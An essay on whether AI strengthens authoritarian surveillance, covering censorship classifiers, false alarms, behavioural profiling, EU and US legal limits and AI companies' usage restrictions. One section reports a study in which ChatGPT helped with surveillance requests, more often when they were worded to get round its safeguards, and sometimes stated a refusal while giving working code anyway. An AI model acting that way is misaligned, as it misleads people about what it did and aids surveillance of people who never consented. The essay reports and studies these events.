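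*Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) models this idea with a ruler who doesn't know whether he is popular. People praise a popular ruler in public, but they may also praise an unpopular one out of fear, and they are more likely to do so in a more repressive regime. Suppose the ruler initially thinks he has a 40% chance of being popular. If an unpopular ruler would hear praise half the time, hearing it raises his estimate to 57%. If an unpopular ruler would hear it 90% of the time, it raises his estimate only to 43%, so he learns almost nothing.

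A ruler who doesn't know whether the praise he hears is sincere can call out his security forces, which is costly but keeps him in power, or save the money and hope the praise is sincere. A moderately repressive ruler may choose to save the money and lose power. A very repressive one doesn't need to know, because his forces are already in place and calling them out costs little. So a harsh ruler's ignorance wastes money but doesn't necessarily threaten his power, and it would matter even less if AI made repression cheaper. This assumes the forces obey, but Ceaușescu's army changed sides after he called out his forces.

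### Training software on censored text

Repression could make monitoring software less accurate, a problem the political scientist Eddie Yang calls the digital dictator's dilemma. If people censor themselves, and censors delete much of what remains, the text used to train the software contains few examples of the dissent it is supposed to recognise. Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023) describes his test, which used 10 million posts from the Chinese social network Weibo and a real company's model for scoring political sensitivity. According to his abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), the software censored less accurately where there had been more censorship and repression in the past. The loss of accuracy was greater during crises, and more data of the same kind did not fix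 it.

Censored text also changes what a model learns about politics. In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, Yang and Roberts (2021) trained one version of their language software on Baidu Baike, a Chinese online encyclopedia, and another on the Chinese Wikipedia, which China regularly blocks. The two versions linked words like "democracy" and "freedom" with very different adjectives.

One remedy is to import text from countries where people speak freely. *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, a later article by Yang and a co-author, describes data from democracies as valuable for AI used in repression. Law thinks the benefit is limited, because people on Weibo use puns and code words that rarely appear abroad. He advises Chinese critics on foreign platforms to write plainly, so that censors can't learn the code words from them.

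Law also describes how quickly censorship can adapt. In September 2025 a microphone picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. A user of the messaging app WeChat then sent a colleague a joke about "immortality" that never arrived. On such platforms, software scans content first and human reviewers decide the ambiguous cases.

Yang's experiment is probably a poor guide to current software. The company's model was trained on past decisions about Chinese posts, whereas today's large language models are trained on text from most of the world and can often work out a pun they have never seen. Law's claim that AI can't censor ideas it has never read was more defensible for the older software, though language models still can't detect opinions that people don't write down.

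### False alarms and officials who cheat

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that better software won't solve rulers' problem of identifying dissenters. Dissenters are rare, so most alerts will be false, as with other rare targets. A ruler who raises the alert threshold misses real opponents, and one who lowers it angers everyone else. They think Chinese policy swings between these two errors, and cite the sudden end of the Covid restrictions in December 2022.

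They go too far in calling this limit mathematical, because it depends on the error rate, which better software can reduce. If one person in 10,000 is a dissenter and the system wrongly flags one in 100,000 of the others, about nine in ten of the people it flags will be dissenters. London's face matching has a false alarm rate close to that, although recognising a face is far easier than recognising a dissenter. An autocrat may also mind false alarms less than a democratic police force would, since arresting some innocent people frightens others. But such arrests can eventually backfire, because people who expect to be punished whatever they do have less reason to obey.

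Anastasopoulos and Lian are more persuasive about officials. During a banking scandal in Henan province in 2022, local officials reportedly stopped depositors from travelling to protest by turning their Covid health codes red, so the data showed infections that did not exist. A central government that relies on such a system may learn mostly what its local officials want it to think, and faster software doesn't stop them from falsifying the data.

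### Does watching conduct solve the problem?

People can hide their opinions more easily than their habits. A dissident who writes nothing online still has to meet friends, travel and spend money, and software can record all of this without classifying any text. The Golden Shield's alerts about petitioners' train bookings worked this way. Cao, Li and Yue (2025) studied a commercial Chinese censorship system and found that its decisions differed notably from those of human censors. They concluded that its main strength was profiling users on a large scale. Police can use such profiles to decide whose friends to question, even if the system's censorship is mediocre.

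Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI reliably finds people whom the state already suspects, but they doubt that it can pick out future opponents from millions of ordinary citizens. Behavior is a weak guide to future opposition, since most people who visit a dissident's café have no political reason for going. People also change their behavior once they learn what the state is recording. For example, they can leave their phones at home.

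Even complete records of conduct would not show how many people are unhappy. Some people who dislike the government would protest only after thousands of others had, and until then they behave like everyone else. Many of those who held up blank sheets of paper in China's 2022 protests had no record of activism. A ruler who monitors conduct can therefore avoid the information problem when looking for organisers, but much of the problem remains when trying to predict a revolution. Finding organisers may be enough to keep a ruler in power most of the time.

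Private conversations with chatbots could fill part of the gap, since a government with access to the logs would have unusually frank data. But users would probably stop being so frank once they found out, and the government would face the old dilemma again.

### Language models as surveillance assistants

Governments need technical skill as well as data to monitor people, and chatbots supply some of that skill cheaply. In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026), Ayana Hussain and Nicholas Vincent of Simon Fraser University put 110 surveillance requests to the public version of ChatGPT that spring. The chatbot gave substantive help with 33 of the 55 plain requests and 40 of the 55 worded to get round its safeguards. A few replies stated a refusal and then included working code for a reduced version of the request.

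ChatGPT helped with six of the seven plain requests about planning cameras and other equipment, but with only two of the seven about automated systems that score people and act on the result. Some requests were close to ordinary engineering, such as one for a network of cameras with face recognition, which a stadium might lawfully want in some countries. The researchers wrote the requests to explore what the chatbot would produce, and they stress that the rates don't show how often ChatGPT complies in general. They mostly asked for one-paragraph answers, which are far from a working system, and didn't test whether the advice was any good.

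The study is better evidence that know-how is becoming easier to get than that power is becoming concentrated. Easier access to know-how helps a small police force, a suspicious employer or a jealous husband more than it helps China's security ministry, which already has engineers. A large state also has access to everybody's records, which these smaller actors lack.

AI providers can see some of the misuse. In February 2025 OpenAI banned accounts, apparently run from China, that had used ChatGPT to debug a tool for finding posts about human rights demonstrations and passing the results to the Chinese authorities. OpenAI could see this because the work took place on its own computers.

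### Legal limits in Europe and the United States

In Dragu and Lupu's model, legal limits have the opposite effect to technology. They make repression harder, so there is less of it and more open dissent. How much harder they make it depends on who has to obey them.

The European Union's AI Act has the broadest bans, which took effect on 2 February 2025. It prohibits scoring people on their social behaviour or personality if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated area of life, or to treatment out of proportion to what they did. This ban comes close to outlawing the combined score in Tirole's model, and it applies to companies as well as governments. The Act also bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions for finding missing people and victims of certain crimes, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and locating people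 suspected of serious crimes listed in the Act. Police normally need approval from a court or an independent authority first.

The Act's exceptions matter most for the concentration of power. It does not cover systems used solely for national security or defence, and its ban on facial recognition applies only to live use, while searches of recorded footage face lighter rules. Companies risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, but each country decides whether to fine its own public authorities. Hungary passed its law allowing facial recognition at banned marches about six weeks after the Act's bans took effect. Whether that was legal depends partly on whether police identify people during the march or afterwards, though marchers are identified either way.

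In the United States the main limits come from the courts. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of records showing where someone's phone has been. It added that the decision did not call ordinary security cameras into question. In 2021 a federal appeals court applied the same reasoning to a plane that had filmed most of Baltimore in daylight, and held that police could not use the recordings to follow people's movements without a warrant. In January 2026 a federal judge in Virginia ruled that Norfolk's network of Flock plate readers did not yet reveal enough of people's movements to require one. On this reasoning, protection begins only once a network is dense enough to reveal most of a person's movements, so a city can build much of such a network before police need a warrant to use it.

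Some states have set clearer rules. New Hampshire makes police delete most plate readings within three minutes, Virginia allows 21 days, and in 2025 Montana restricted police from buying personal data that would otherwise require a warrant. Data sharing can undermine such rules. In August 2025 the Illinois secretary of state said that Flock had given federal border officers access to data from Illinois cameras, in breach of state law. *The Law Can't Keep Up with Flock's AI Surveillance* (Bondank, 2026), written with Matthew Cavedon of the libertarian Cato Institute, warns that the company's network can track dissenters.

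Sania and colleagues compared six systems in different countries, including Flock, British facial recognition vans and a Chinese police platform used in Xinjiang. Executive bodies, particularly security and military ones, often ran centralised systems without formal outside oversight. Where many agencies and companies shared a system, each could leave responsibility to the others. Staff who were supposed to check the software's output often failed to, making human review a formality. Splitting up control, the usual democratic protection against concentrated power, therefore doesn't help much unless somebody is clearly responsible.

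### What AI companies refuse to sell

The companies that make the models can impose limits of their own. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military intelligence unit after the *Guardian* reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. The same month Semafor reported that White House officials were annoyed with Anthropic because its ban on domestic surveillance had stopped contractors from using its models for some federal law enforcement work.

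That disagreement became an open dispute in February 2026. The Department of War wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The department said it did not intend to do either and that a supplier should not dictate military policy. When Anthropic refused to yield, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the department moved to label the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, and in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related measure.

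The disagreement was over the word "lawful". A promise to obey the law rules out little if the law lets agencies buy people's location and browsing records, a gap Amodei complained about. OpenAI signed its own agreement with the department within hours of the department's break with Anthropic. After criticism, OpenAI announced changes that ruled out deliberately tracking Americans, including with purchased data.

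A company's refusal restores, in a small way, the check that reluctant staff used to provide. But the government can punish the company or switch to a competitor, and the public didn't elect the company either. An agency can also download an open-weight model and run it on its own computers, where no supplier can see what it is doing or cut it off.
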